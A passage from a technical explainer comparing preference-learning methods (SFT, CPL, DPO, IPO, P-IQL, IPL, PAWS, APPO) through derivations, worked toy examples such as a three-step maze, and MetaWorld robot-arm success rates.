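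The theorem therefore relies on annotator noise having the assumed size. Suppose the true gap is 2 but careless annotators choose the good action only 73% of the time. CPL at $\alpha = 1$ then converges to a policy that takes the good action 73% of the time, however much data there is. The developer also has to know how annotators discount later events, which Hejna and colleagues list as a limitation because the discount would be hard to communicate to annotators. The "optimal policy" in the theorem is optimal for reward plus the randomness bonus, so in the two-action example it takes the bad action 12% of the time. A policy that maximised only reward would never take it.

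Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL learns the optimal advantage function of some reward, regardless of how many comparisons it has. This result is much weaker than the theorem, because the proof uses $\alpha \log \pi$ itself as the reward, which works for any policy that gives every action positive probability, including one trained by SFT.

### Adding a reference policy: DPO

A language model developer usually starts with a model that already writes well. Rewarding it for randomness would be a bad idea, and rewarding it for staying close to the starting model makes more sense. This is the approach of DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The underlying objective is

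$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a complete response. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero if the policies are the same and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets its price. The optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

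$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. It disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving the DPO loss:

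$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big)\right]$$

*FestDPO* (2026) states the upshot concisely: under the Bradley-Terry model, this loss and the KL-regularised objective have the same optimal policy.

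DPO is also a special case of CPL with a reference policy. If an episode ends after one action, the advantage is $r(s,a) - V^*(s)$ because there are no future rewards. If both segments start in the same state, $V^*(s)$ cancels and the regret model becomes a comparison of rewards. Replacing the bonus for randomness with a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the identity from $A^* = \alpha\log\pi^*$ to $A^* = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting this into the preference model gives the DPO loss.

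With no discount, the loss is the same whether the whole response or each token counts as one action, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Hejna and colleagues also derive the version for longer segments that start in different states. This version relies on the unusual assumption that annotators judge each action against the best policy that stays close to the reference. The researchers suggest this might happen if users have only ever seen a fixed set of behaviours.

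The reference policy is particularly useful when responses differ in length. Suppose a 20-token and a 40-token response both have an average log-probability of −1 per token. Their CPL scores at $\alpha = 1$ are −20 and −40, so before training, the model predicts that an annotator will almost never choose the longer one. DPO measures each response against its own probability under the reference, so both scores start at zero. In Hejna and colleagues' robot experiments, the segments in a pair have the same length, which largely avoids the problem.

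### The gradient beside that of SFT

The gradients show most directly what the rejected segment contributes. The SFT gradient has one term for each preferred action, always with a coefficient of 1. The CPL gradient also has terms for the rejected actions, and its coefficient varies from pair to pair:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w_\theta\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \sum_t \gamma^t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)\Big]$$

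where $w_\theta$ is the probability that the current policy's scores give to the choice the annotator did *not* make. Training raises the log-probabilities of preferred actions, as in SFT, but it also lowers those of rejected actions. The DPO gradient has the same form, with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ and no discount. The reference policy is fixed, so its gradient is zero and it affects training only through $w_\theta$.

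One step with each method shows the difference. Both start from the probabilities in the earlier three-action example and use a learning rate of 1. DPO uses $\beta = 1$ and the starting policy as its reference.

| | Preferred action | Rejected action | Action in neither segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one SFT step | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| After one DPO step | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

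Unlike SFT, DPO treats the rejected action differently from the unseen one. It raises the preferred logit by 0.5, lowers the rejected logit by 0.5 and leaves the unseen action's logit unchanged. The unseen action loses some probability only because the preferred action gains more than the rejected one loses.

The weight $w_\theta$ depends on the margin, which is the preferred segment's score minus the rejected segment's. At a margin of −2, where the policy ranks the pair incorrectly, the weight is 0.88. It falls to 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect, while in SFT every pair keeps its full weight throughout training.

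"Ranks" means different things in the two losses, though. CPL compares log-probabilities, so a preferred segment that is unlikely under the policy starts with a large weight. DPO compares *changes* in log-probability relative to the reference policy. These changes are all zero before training, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, regardless of which response is more likely under the model.

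In the chatbot example, suppose an annotator preferred "Canberra, since 1901" to a string of random characters, and their log-probabilities are −5 and −60. Under CPL at $\alpha = 1$, the weight is around $10^{-24}$, so the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. Under DPO, the weight starts at 0.5, and some of the training makes the gibberish even less likely. If a careless annotator instead rejected the correct answer, "Canberra, since 1927", either loss lowers its probability. SFT makes the same update in both cases. Contrastive training can therefore learn more from a good comparison, but a mislabelled one can do harm that SFT avoids.

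Actions common to both segments cancel if they occur in the same state and, with a discount, at the same step. In "The capital is Canberra, since 1901" and "The capital is Sydney, since 1901", the first three words have the same context in both responses, so their contributions to the gradient are equal and opposite. The date doesn't cancel exactly, because "1901" occurs in different states, after "Canberra" in one response and "Sydney" in the other. Training raises its probability in one context and lowers it in the other. A neural network uses mostly the same parameters for both contexts, so the two effects should largely offset each other. Nothing in the pair shows that the date is wrong, so the policy doesn't learn this, but a contrastive loss reinforces the error much less than SFT does.

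### The 10% example

The behaviour policy takes the good action 10% of the time, the reward gap is 2, and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. In 1,000 random pairs, about 810 contain two bad actions, 10 contain two good ones and 180 contain one of each. When both actions are the same, their log-probabilities cancel in a contrastive loss, so the 810 pairs that limit SFT have no effect on training, and neither do the 10. Training depends only on the 180 mixed pairs, and annotators prefer the good action in about 159 of them.

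Hejna and colleagues work out CPL's optimum for this situation. If one action beats another $c_1$ times and loses $c_2$ times, then

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} = \log\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, CPL therefore takes the good action 159/180, or 88%, of the time. The behaviour policy's 10% doesn't appear in the formula, so a behaviour policy that took the good action half the time would give the same answer. The estimate would be more precise, because there would be more mixed pairs.

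DPO with the behaviour policy as its reference starts from odds of 0.1 to 0.9 and multiplies them by $e^{2/\beta}$. This raises the probability from 10% to 45% at $\beta = 1$ and to 86% at $\beta = 0.5$.

| Training method | Good action, labels with Bradley-Terry noise | Good action, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (behaviour policy) | 10% | 10% |
| SFT on preferred segments | 17% | 19% |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 45% | tends to 100% |
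| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 86% | tends to 100% |
| CPL, $\alpha = 1$ | 88% | tends to 100% |

All entries assume unlimited data, a single state, and a policy that can represent any probabilities. The DPO results also depend on the reference. With a reference that took both actions equally often, DPO at $\beta = 1$ would also reach 88%.

DPO and CPL both predict the annotators' choices perfectly, so the difference between 45% and 88% doesn't mean that CPL has learned more about the annotators. DPO at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the good action's probability by 4.5 and the bad action's by 0.61. The logarithms of these factors, 1.51 and −0.49, differ by the full gap of 2, compared with 0.60 under SFT. The two contrastive policies differ in how much weight they give to the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The developer has to choose that weight because the comparisons don't determine it.

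With perfect labels, the optimum no longer depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the reference. The good action wins every mixed pair, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin is best. The good action's probability therefore tends to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) recounts the argument that DPO overfits to near-deterministic preferences and ignores its KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a related warning from Azar and colleagues that DPO can converge to deterministic actions. Theoretical work has to rule the problem out by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), for example, considers only policies whose log-ratios are finite and assumes that one of them attains the minimum loss.

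Certainty is the right answer in this example because the good action really is better. But training also pushes towards certainty when an action wins every comparison only because the dataset is small, since three wins out of three produce the same limit as 3,000 out of 3,000. A real training run stops short of that limit because the weight $w_\theta$ is already down to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Where it stops depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on the preferences.

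Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. For each pair, it trains the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.25$ the target is 2, so even with perfect labels the probability of the good action stops at 45%. The drawback is that the size of the step depends on the developer's choice of $\tau$ rather than on how consistent the annotators are.

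### Long segments

In the length-64 example, the average winner has 34.3 good actions and 29.7 bad ones, and the average loser has the reverse. On average, a contrastive loss therefore raises the probability of good actions 34.3 times per pair and lowers it 29.7 times, a net of about 4.5 increases. Bad actions get a net of about 4.5 decreases.

To find where this leads, assume that the policy takes the good action with the same probability $p$ at every step, and ignore discounting. If the winner has $n^+$ good actions and the loser has $n^-$, the margin under CPL is

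$$\alpha\,(n^+ - n^-)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The annotator never errs, so $n^+ - n^-$ is never negative, and raising $p$ lowers the loss on every pair that isn't a tie. Training therefore pushes the policy towards taking the good action every time, and DPO has the same limiting policy. If the labels instead follow the regret model with a gap of 2 per action, CPL at $\alpha = 1$ converges to taking the good action 88% of the time at any segment length, while SFT at length 64 still converges to about 53.5%.

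This argument depends heavily on the shared probability, which lets the policy treat good actions in different states alike, so evidence accumulates across pairs. On any single pair, a contrastive update raises the probability of all the winner's actions, including about 30 bad ones, and lowers the probability of all the loser's, including about 30 good ones. These errors average out only if the same or similar actions appear in many other comparisons. If every state occurred once and the network shared nothing between states, the policy would keep the bad actions from the winners, much as it does in SFT.

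The solution is different in the gripper example, where the annotator's choice depends on a single step. SFT reaches 75% at that step, while a contrastive loss with perfect labels pushes the figure towards 100%. At the other 63 steps, the comparisons carry no information about which action is better, and the two contrastive losses give different results. Suppose the recorded arm approaches from the left 90% of the time. SFT keeps the 90%, and so does DPO if the behaviour policy is its reference. CPL's optimum is 50%, because without a preference only the bonus for randomness affects the result. That is correct if annotators are indifferent between left and right, but risky if there was a reason to favour the left that they didn't notice.

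### What the comparisons leave open

A contrastive loss uses both segments, but only the difference between their scores, so the policy can't learn how good either one is on its own. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. So the missing information isn't needed to choose among responses whose relative rewards are all known.

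This is more harmful when the best response isn't in the data. The Canberra pair can't teach the policy to look for a third answer. SFT has the same limitation and is worse in one respect, because it trains the policy to copy the preferred response.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. A policy with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero. It has eliminated the rejected response, but the preferred response is less likely than before, and most of the probability is on a response that no annotator has judged. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the preferred response has a probability of 1.

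The example shows what the loss permits, which isn't always what training produces. If each response had a separate logit, gradient descent on this pair would raise the first logit, lower the second and leave the third unchanged, so the preferred response's probability would end up near 1. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, because its responses share parameters. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation covers every possible response, but the loss computed from pairs constrains only the ratio between the two responses in each pair, which limits how much the penalty helps. *Preference as Reward* points out the same weakness in IPO. Many policies therefore fit the same comparisons equally well, which is why Hejna and colleagues add a regulariser, $\lambda$, that favours policies close to the recorded behaviour.

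## Fitting a reward first, then training a policy

Contrastive losses and SFT on preferred segments use only recordings that somebody has compared. A robotics lab may have many hours of recordings but only a few hundred comparisons, so neither method uses most of its data, except perhaps in an initial round of behaviour cloning. A reward model makes the rest usable because it can score any recorded step.

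### The four steps of P-IQL

The standard offline version is Preference IQL (P-IQL), which Hejna and colleagues used as a baseline for CPL. It combines a reward model with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

The developer begins by fitting a reward function $r_\psi$, a neural network with parameters $\psi$, under the partial-return model:

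$$\mathcal{L}_r(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\sigma^+,\sigma^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^+,a_t^+) - \sum_t r_\psi(s_t^-,a_t^-)\Big)\right]$$

This is the CPL loss without the discount and with a reward in place of $\alpha\log\pi_\theta$. Unlike the probabilities of actions in a state, rewards don't have to sum to 1, so the network could give every action a high score.

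The fitted function then labels every step in the full set of recordings $\mathcal{B}$, compared or not, with a reward $\hat r(s,a) = r_\psi(s,a)$.

Next, IQL learns two value functions by alternating between two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big|\rho - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

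Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The first loss trains $Q(s,a)$ to equal the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state. The second loss multiplies the squared error by $\rho$ when the recorded action is worth more than $V(s)$ and by $1-\rho$ when it is worth less. This makes $V(s)$ an *expectile* of the values of the actions recorded in that state, which is their average at $\rho = 0.5$ and approaches the highest of them as $\rho$ approaches 1. If a tenth of the recorded actions are worth 2 and the rest are worth 0, the average is 0.2, and the expectile is 0.41 at $\rho = 0.7$ and 1.0 at $\rho = 0.9$.

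Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest $Q$-value of any action in $s'$, including actions that never occur in the recordings. The network's values for those actions are only guesses, and taking the maximum selects the ones that are too high. IQL avoids this by evaluating $Q$ only at recorded actions. It uses two functions to separate the choice of action from randomness in the environment. If a single expectile covered both, an ordinary action that once happened to turn out well would look valuable. The squared loss for $Q$ therefore averages over random outcomes first, and the expectile loss for $V$ then picks out the upper end of the $Q$-values across actions.

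Finally, IQL extracts a policy by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/T}\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

where $T$ is a temperature. (Kostrikov and colleagues write its inverse, $1/T$, as $\beta$.) Hejna and colleagues set $\rho = 0.7$, $T = 1/3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

### Imitation with graded weights

The last step is behaviour cloning with a weight on each action. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) uses the same step to train a robot and describes it as a weighted regression on the recorded actions. The weight depends on the estimated advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. An action with an advantage of zero has a weight of 1, as it would in SFT. At $T = 1/3$, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of 20, and −1 gives 0.05.

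| Method | Action in a preferred segment | Action in a rejected segment | Action in a recording nobody compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred segments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage-weighted cloning | $e^{A(s,a)/T}$ | $e^{A(s,a)/T}$ | $e^{A(s,a)/T}$ |
| CPL | $+\alpha\gamma^t w_\theta$ | $-\alpha\gamma^t w_\theta$ | 0 |
| DPO | $+\beta w_\theta$ | $-\beta w_\theta$ | 0 |

Advantage weighting assigns weights without regard to which segment won. If a robot arm reaches neatly for a handle and then drops it, the segment may lose its comparison, but the reach can still have a large weight. SFT would discard the reach, and a contrastive loss would make it less likely.

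However, the weights are always positive, so advantage-weighted cloning never pushes an action's probability down directly. If the recordings contain only bad actions in some state, the policy copies them. Like SFT, the method also has the safeguard of giving no weight to unrecorded actions.

With unlimited data and a flexible policy, the loss is lowest when each action's probability matches its weighted share of the recordings:

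$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/T}$$

This is the formula for DPO's optimum with the behaviour policy as the reference and $T$ in place of $\beta$, so the two methods give the same results in the 10% example with Bradley-Terry labels. The reward model and value functions have no advantage over a contrastive loss when there is only one decision. The two methods differ when one decision leads to another.

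### Joining two recordings

For example, a robot moves through a small maze in three-step episodes. From the start it can enter a hall or a side room. The side room gives a reward of 1, and the robot stays there. The hall leads to a junction, from which the robot can go to the goal, which gives a reward of 3, or to a dead end, which gives none. The recordings consist of two-step segments, and rewards are not discounted.

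| Segment | Path | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | start → hall → junction | 0 | 0 |
| Side room | start → side room → side room | 1 | 2 |
| Goal | hall → junction → goal | 3 | 0 |
| Dead end | hall → junction → dead end | 0 | 3 |

Hall and side-room segments are equally common, and there are four dead-end segments for every goal segment. No segment runs from the start to the goal, but the hall and goal segments overlap and together cover the whole route. Researchers call combining them *stitching*.

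Suppose the reward model has recovered the true rewards. A fifth of the actions recorded at the junction are worth 3 and the rest are worth 0, so their average value is 0.6. The side room is worth 1, so a method that used average values would choose it. IQL's expectile for the junction is 1.11 at $\rho = 0.7$ and 2.08 at $\rho = 0.9$. The first loss passes this value back to the hall and then to the first step, so entering the hall has a higher value than entering the side room. At $T = 1/3$, the extracted policy enters the hall 58% of the time with $\rho = 0.7$ and 96% with $\rho = 0.9$. At the junction it almost always turns towards the goal.

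Kostrikov and colleagues draw the same distinction between their method and "single-step" methods, which either learn the value of the behaviour policy or use no values. They report that single-step methods do well on simple locomotion but very poorly on mazes that require stitching.

SFT on preferred segments cannot pass value from a later reward back to the steps that led to it. Suppose an annotator compares random pairs of segments that begin in the same place and always chooses the one with the higher partial return. The annotator prefers the side-room segment to the hall segment because the hall segment ends before the reward, so SFT lowers the chance of entering the hall from 50% to 25%. At the junction, it raises the chance of choosing the goal from 20% to 36%. The trained policy therefore reaches the goal 9% of the time, compared with 10% for a policy that clones everything.

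A cloned policy can still join segments by accident. It chooses its action separately in each state, so it may follow the hall segment and then the goal segment if it has learned from both. But nothing in the SFT loss makes it more likely to enter the hall because the hall leads to a goal.

### Where the foresight comes from

CPL has no value function either, so whether it can stitch depends on the annotator. Only the comparison between the hall and side-room segments directly tests the robot's two opening moves against each other. Under partial return, the side room scores 1 higher, and from this comparison alone CPL at $\alpha = 1$ would enter the hall 27% of the time. Under regret, the hall scores 2 higher, and CPL would enter it 88% of the time, because an annotator who judges by regret has already taken into account that the goal is within reach past the junction.

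The same foresight helps SFT. Perfect regret labels raise its chance of entering the hall to 75% and its chance of reaching the goal to 27%. At the junction, the factor-of-two limit still applies to SFT, whereas under a contrastive loss the chance of choosing the goal approaches 100%.

CPL can combine recordings without planning if annotators do the planning for it. This is reasonable to expect in a maze that annotators can see from above. It is less reasonable if they don't know what a robot can do from its final position, or if they were told to consider only the events in the clip, as Christiano and colleagues' annotators were.

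P-IQL is less sensitive to the kind of label. When annotators judge by regret but the developer fits a reward under partial return, the fitted "reward" estimates the optimal advantage. Hejna and colleagues prove that using this advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, provided the estimate has no error and the objective includes the bonus for randomness. In the maze, the fitted rewards would be −2 for the side room, −3 for the dead end and 0 for the other steps, and the route to the goal would still be best. Planning also becomes easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

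Unlabelled recordings add to the advantage of the reward-based route. If the lab has a thousand more recordings of robots moving through other parts of the maze, P-IQL can use them to learn where actions lead, even if annotators never see them. Contrastive methods can also make some use of such data. For experiments with only 100 or 500 human preferences, Hejna and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, used it to label many more pairs, and trained CPL on those. This extends the comparisons to new recordings without needing a reward for each step, but CPL still uses a contrastive loss and has no value function.

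### When the reward credits the wrong steps

The maze example assumed that the reward model had recovered every step's true reward. The comparisons don't guarantee this, because they depend only on the total for each segment. Suppose the model instead gives −3 for entering the hall, +3 for moving on to the junction, 0 for reaching the goal and −3 for the dead end. The four segments have the same totals as before, so the model predicts every comparison just as well. But the full route to the goal now adds up to 0, less than the 1 available in the side room, so P-IQL would choose the side room. Segments cut at other points could rule out these rewards. A segment from the junction to the goal, for example, would show how much the last step is worth.

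In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted the fitted rewards for a task in which a simulated arm closes a box. The true reward varied over the segment, but the fitted one was almost flat. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher total. This overstates the effect, since the logistic loss keeps widening the gap, though more and more slowly. A simpler reason is that the loss has the same gradient for the reward of every step in a segment, so the model can only learn that one step mattered more than another from other comparisons that include similar steps.

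They address this with a recording of an expert demonstrating the task. They measure how far each step in a segment is from the nearest step in the recording and give closer steps more weight in the segment's total, so the reward model attributes more of the annotator's choice to those steps. One demonstration was enough in their experiments, but someone still has to be able to perform the task.

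*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using only the total score of each segment. It fits an advantage function to the comparisons, sums the function's scores over each segment $\sigma$ to get $A(\sigma)$, and clones every action in the segment with the same weight, $e^{A(\sigma)/T}$. The way credit is divided among the steps doesn't affect the weight if the total is the same. The weight comes from maximising the average advantage over all distributions of segments within a fixed KL divergence of the recorded one. The solution multiplies each segment's recorded probability by this factor.

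The choice of $T$ matters. If it is too high, all segments have nearly equal weight and the method becomes plain cloning. If it is too low, the policy learns from a handful of segments. PAWS sets it through the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of segment $i$. With equal weights this is the number of segments, and it falls to 1 if a single segment has all the weight. On simulated robot arms, Taranovic and colleagues chose $T$ to give 10% of the segments.

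To test the mechanism, they compared policies trained with segment weights and with step weights, and measured how well each policy's probabilities reproduced an expert's ranking of the segments. The rank correlation was higher with segment weights (0.22) than with step weights (0.05), but weak in both cases.

The data also suited PAWS because the recordings came from four policies of different quality, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that step weights would be preferable for segments of mixed quality. In the earlier length-64 example, where every action is independently good or bad, an effective sample size of 10% yields a policy that takes good actions about 60% of the time, even with a perfect advantage function. That is not much more often than under SFT and far less often than under CPL. PAWS also has no value function to carry rewards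 from one recording to another, so in the maze it would depend on the annotator's foresight, as CPL does.

### Errors that pass from the reward to the policy

In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) point out that reward-based methods often train up to four networks: a reward function, one or two value networks and a policy. Each learns from the output of the one before, so a mistake in the reward function affects the value networks and the policy.

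With few labels, the reward model can overfit. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared fitted rewards with true ones for a simulated walking robot and found that the fitted rewards had collapsed towards the middle of the range. Policies based on them earned much less than policies based on the true rewards. More labels don't always help. On a door-opening task, the loss of Hejna and colleagues' reward model fell to nearly zero with two comparisons per segment but only to about 0.16 with sixteen, because they hadn't retuned its training for the larger dataset. They suspect this underfitting is why P-IQL sometimes got worse with more comparisons.

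Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) removes the reward network. It relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, the $Q$-function already determines the reward. Rearranging the equation that defines $Q$ gives

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

In the maze, moving from the hall to the junction has a $Q$-value of 3 and leads to a state worth 3, so its reward must be 0. IPL puts $r_Q$ into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains $Q$ directly on the comparisons, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm keeps improving the estimate of $V$. If each episode has one step, the method reduces to DPO.

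Training on this loss alone can fail to converge. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but in a task that never ends, with $\gamma = 0.99$, it raises every value by 100. As the algorithm pushes values up, the implied rewards can keep rising with them. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on large implied rewards, which also selects one solution from the many that fit the comparisons.

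The undetermined constant can change which policy is best if episodes differ in length. Suppose the side room ended the episode after one step. Subtracting 2 from each reward would make the three-step route to the goal worth −3 and the side room worth −1, although the comparisons would look the same. IPL's penalty determines a constant, but it may not be the one the annotator had in mind. IPL also doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because the loss still depends only on the totals of the implied rewards.

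Overestimation is harder to avoid, because a policy trained to maximise a fitted reward tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates. IQL limits this by never evaluating unrecorded actions, but the recordings may contain many actions unlike any in the comparisons. If the reward model overrates one of them, the upper expectile gives that action more weight. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means assuming the worst plausible case about whatever the data leave uncertain.

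Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models and value functions and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They use a smaller discount factor where the value estimates vary most. For example, a reward ten steps away counts for 90% of its full amount if the discount factor is 0.99 at every step, but only 35% if it is 0.9. Using a smaller factor is pessimistic only if rewards are positive, as in OPRIDE's setting, where they lie between 0 and 1. With negative rewards, it would make uncertain paths look better.

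A more principled approach considers every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (APPO), explain that this search is intractable for neural networks. They replace it with a game in which training alternates between improving the policy and choosing a reward function that makes the policy look bad. For the current policy $\pi$, the reward function minimises

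$$J_r(\pi) - J_r(\mu) + c\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\sigma'\sim\mu}\Big[\big|\Delta_r(\sigma,\sigma') - \Delta_{\hat r}(\sigma,\sigma')\big|\Big]$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\Delta_r(\sigma,\sigma')$ is the difference in total reward between two recorded trajectories. The last term, with weight $c$, penalises departures from the fitted reward $\hat r$. It can be estimated from recorded trajectories that have no preference labels.

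An example with one state shows how this produces pessimism. Rewards lie between 0 and 5. Two actions occur equally often in the recordings and have fitted rewards of 1 and 0, while a third never occurs and has a fitted reward of 5. Ordinary optimisation would choose the third. APPO can lower that action's reward to 0 without adding to the penalty, because the penalty covers only recorded behaviour, and the action then looks worse than the behaviour policy. Narrowing the gap between the two recorded actions by some amount reduces the better action's lead over the behaviour policy by half that amount but adds $c$ times half that amount to the penalty, so the gap stays as it is if $c$ is above 1. The policy therefore settles on the better recorded action.

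The full algorithm expresses the reward through a value function, much as IPL does, because offline training cannot run each new policy to measure its reward. Kang and Oh prove a bound on how much data APPO needs to find a near-optimal policy. The bound assumes that the behaviour policy's trajectories adequately cover those of the optimal policy, so although pessimism can keep a policy away from rewards that the data don't support, it can't supply good behaviour that is missing from the data.

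## Direct comparisons in offline robot control

The calculations so far suggest that imitating preferred segments should improve a policy only slightly, and that a contrastive loss should improve it more if the labels are good. Researchers can test this directly in simulated robot arms by training policies with different methods on the same comparisons and counting how often each completes the task.

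### The CPL experiment

Hejna and colleagues used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm: picking an object out of a bin, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, and sweeping an object into a target. For each task they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 episodes of 250 steps with random noise added to the actions, but success in the recordings ranged from 15.6% for the button to 60.1% for the drawer.

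The researchers cut the recordings into 64-step segments and used a program instead of a human annotator to compare them. They trained a separate policy to 100% success with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used its value estimates to calculate each segment's regret. In each comparison, the program labelled the segment with less regret as preferred.

The sparse dataset has 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs, so each segment appears in one comparison. The dense dataset has 2,500 segments but compares each one with all the others, which makes about 3.1 million pairs, more than any human annotator could judge. Even sorting the 2,500 segments from best to worst would take roughly 25,000 comparisons, assuming the annotator never contradicted herself.

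SFT and CPL both started from a policy trained by behaviour cloning on all segments. As another baseline, the researchers trained a policy to imitate the 10% of whole episodes with the highest true reward. A developer with only preference labels couldn't identify these episodes.

The table gives success rates in percent for dense comparisons, with policies that observe the positions of the arm and the objects directly. The results for the trained policies come from Hejna and colleagues' preprint, and the means are simple averages over the six tasks.

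| Task | Recordings | Cloning the top 10% | SFT | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 55.6 | 62.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| Button Press | 15.6 | 18.9 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Door Open | 54.0 | 57.5 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Drawer Open | 60.1 | 61.5 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 |
| Plate Slide | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 61.1 |
| Sweep Into | 42.3 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 70.4 |
| Mean | 43.6 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |

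CPL did best on every task. P-IQL beat SFT on five of the six, but on Button Press it was barely better than the recordings. The published version of the paper also includes results for PPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm that collected 3.84 million extra steps from the simulator. Even with 25 times as much data as the dense dataset, PPO didn't consistently beat CPL.

### Why SFT hardly moves

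The preprint repeated the comparison with sparse labels and with policies that see only camera images. These are the six-task means:

| Observations and labels | SFT | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 |
| Positions, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| Images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

With position observations, SFT scored almost identically on the two datasets, even though the sparse dataset has eight times as many segments and the dense dataset has about 300 times as many comparisons. The factor-of-two limit on imitation predicts this. If SFT counts every win in the dense dataset, even the best segment gets only twice the average weight, so the extra comparisons don't make the selection stricter.

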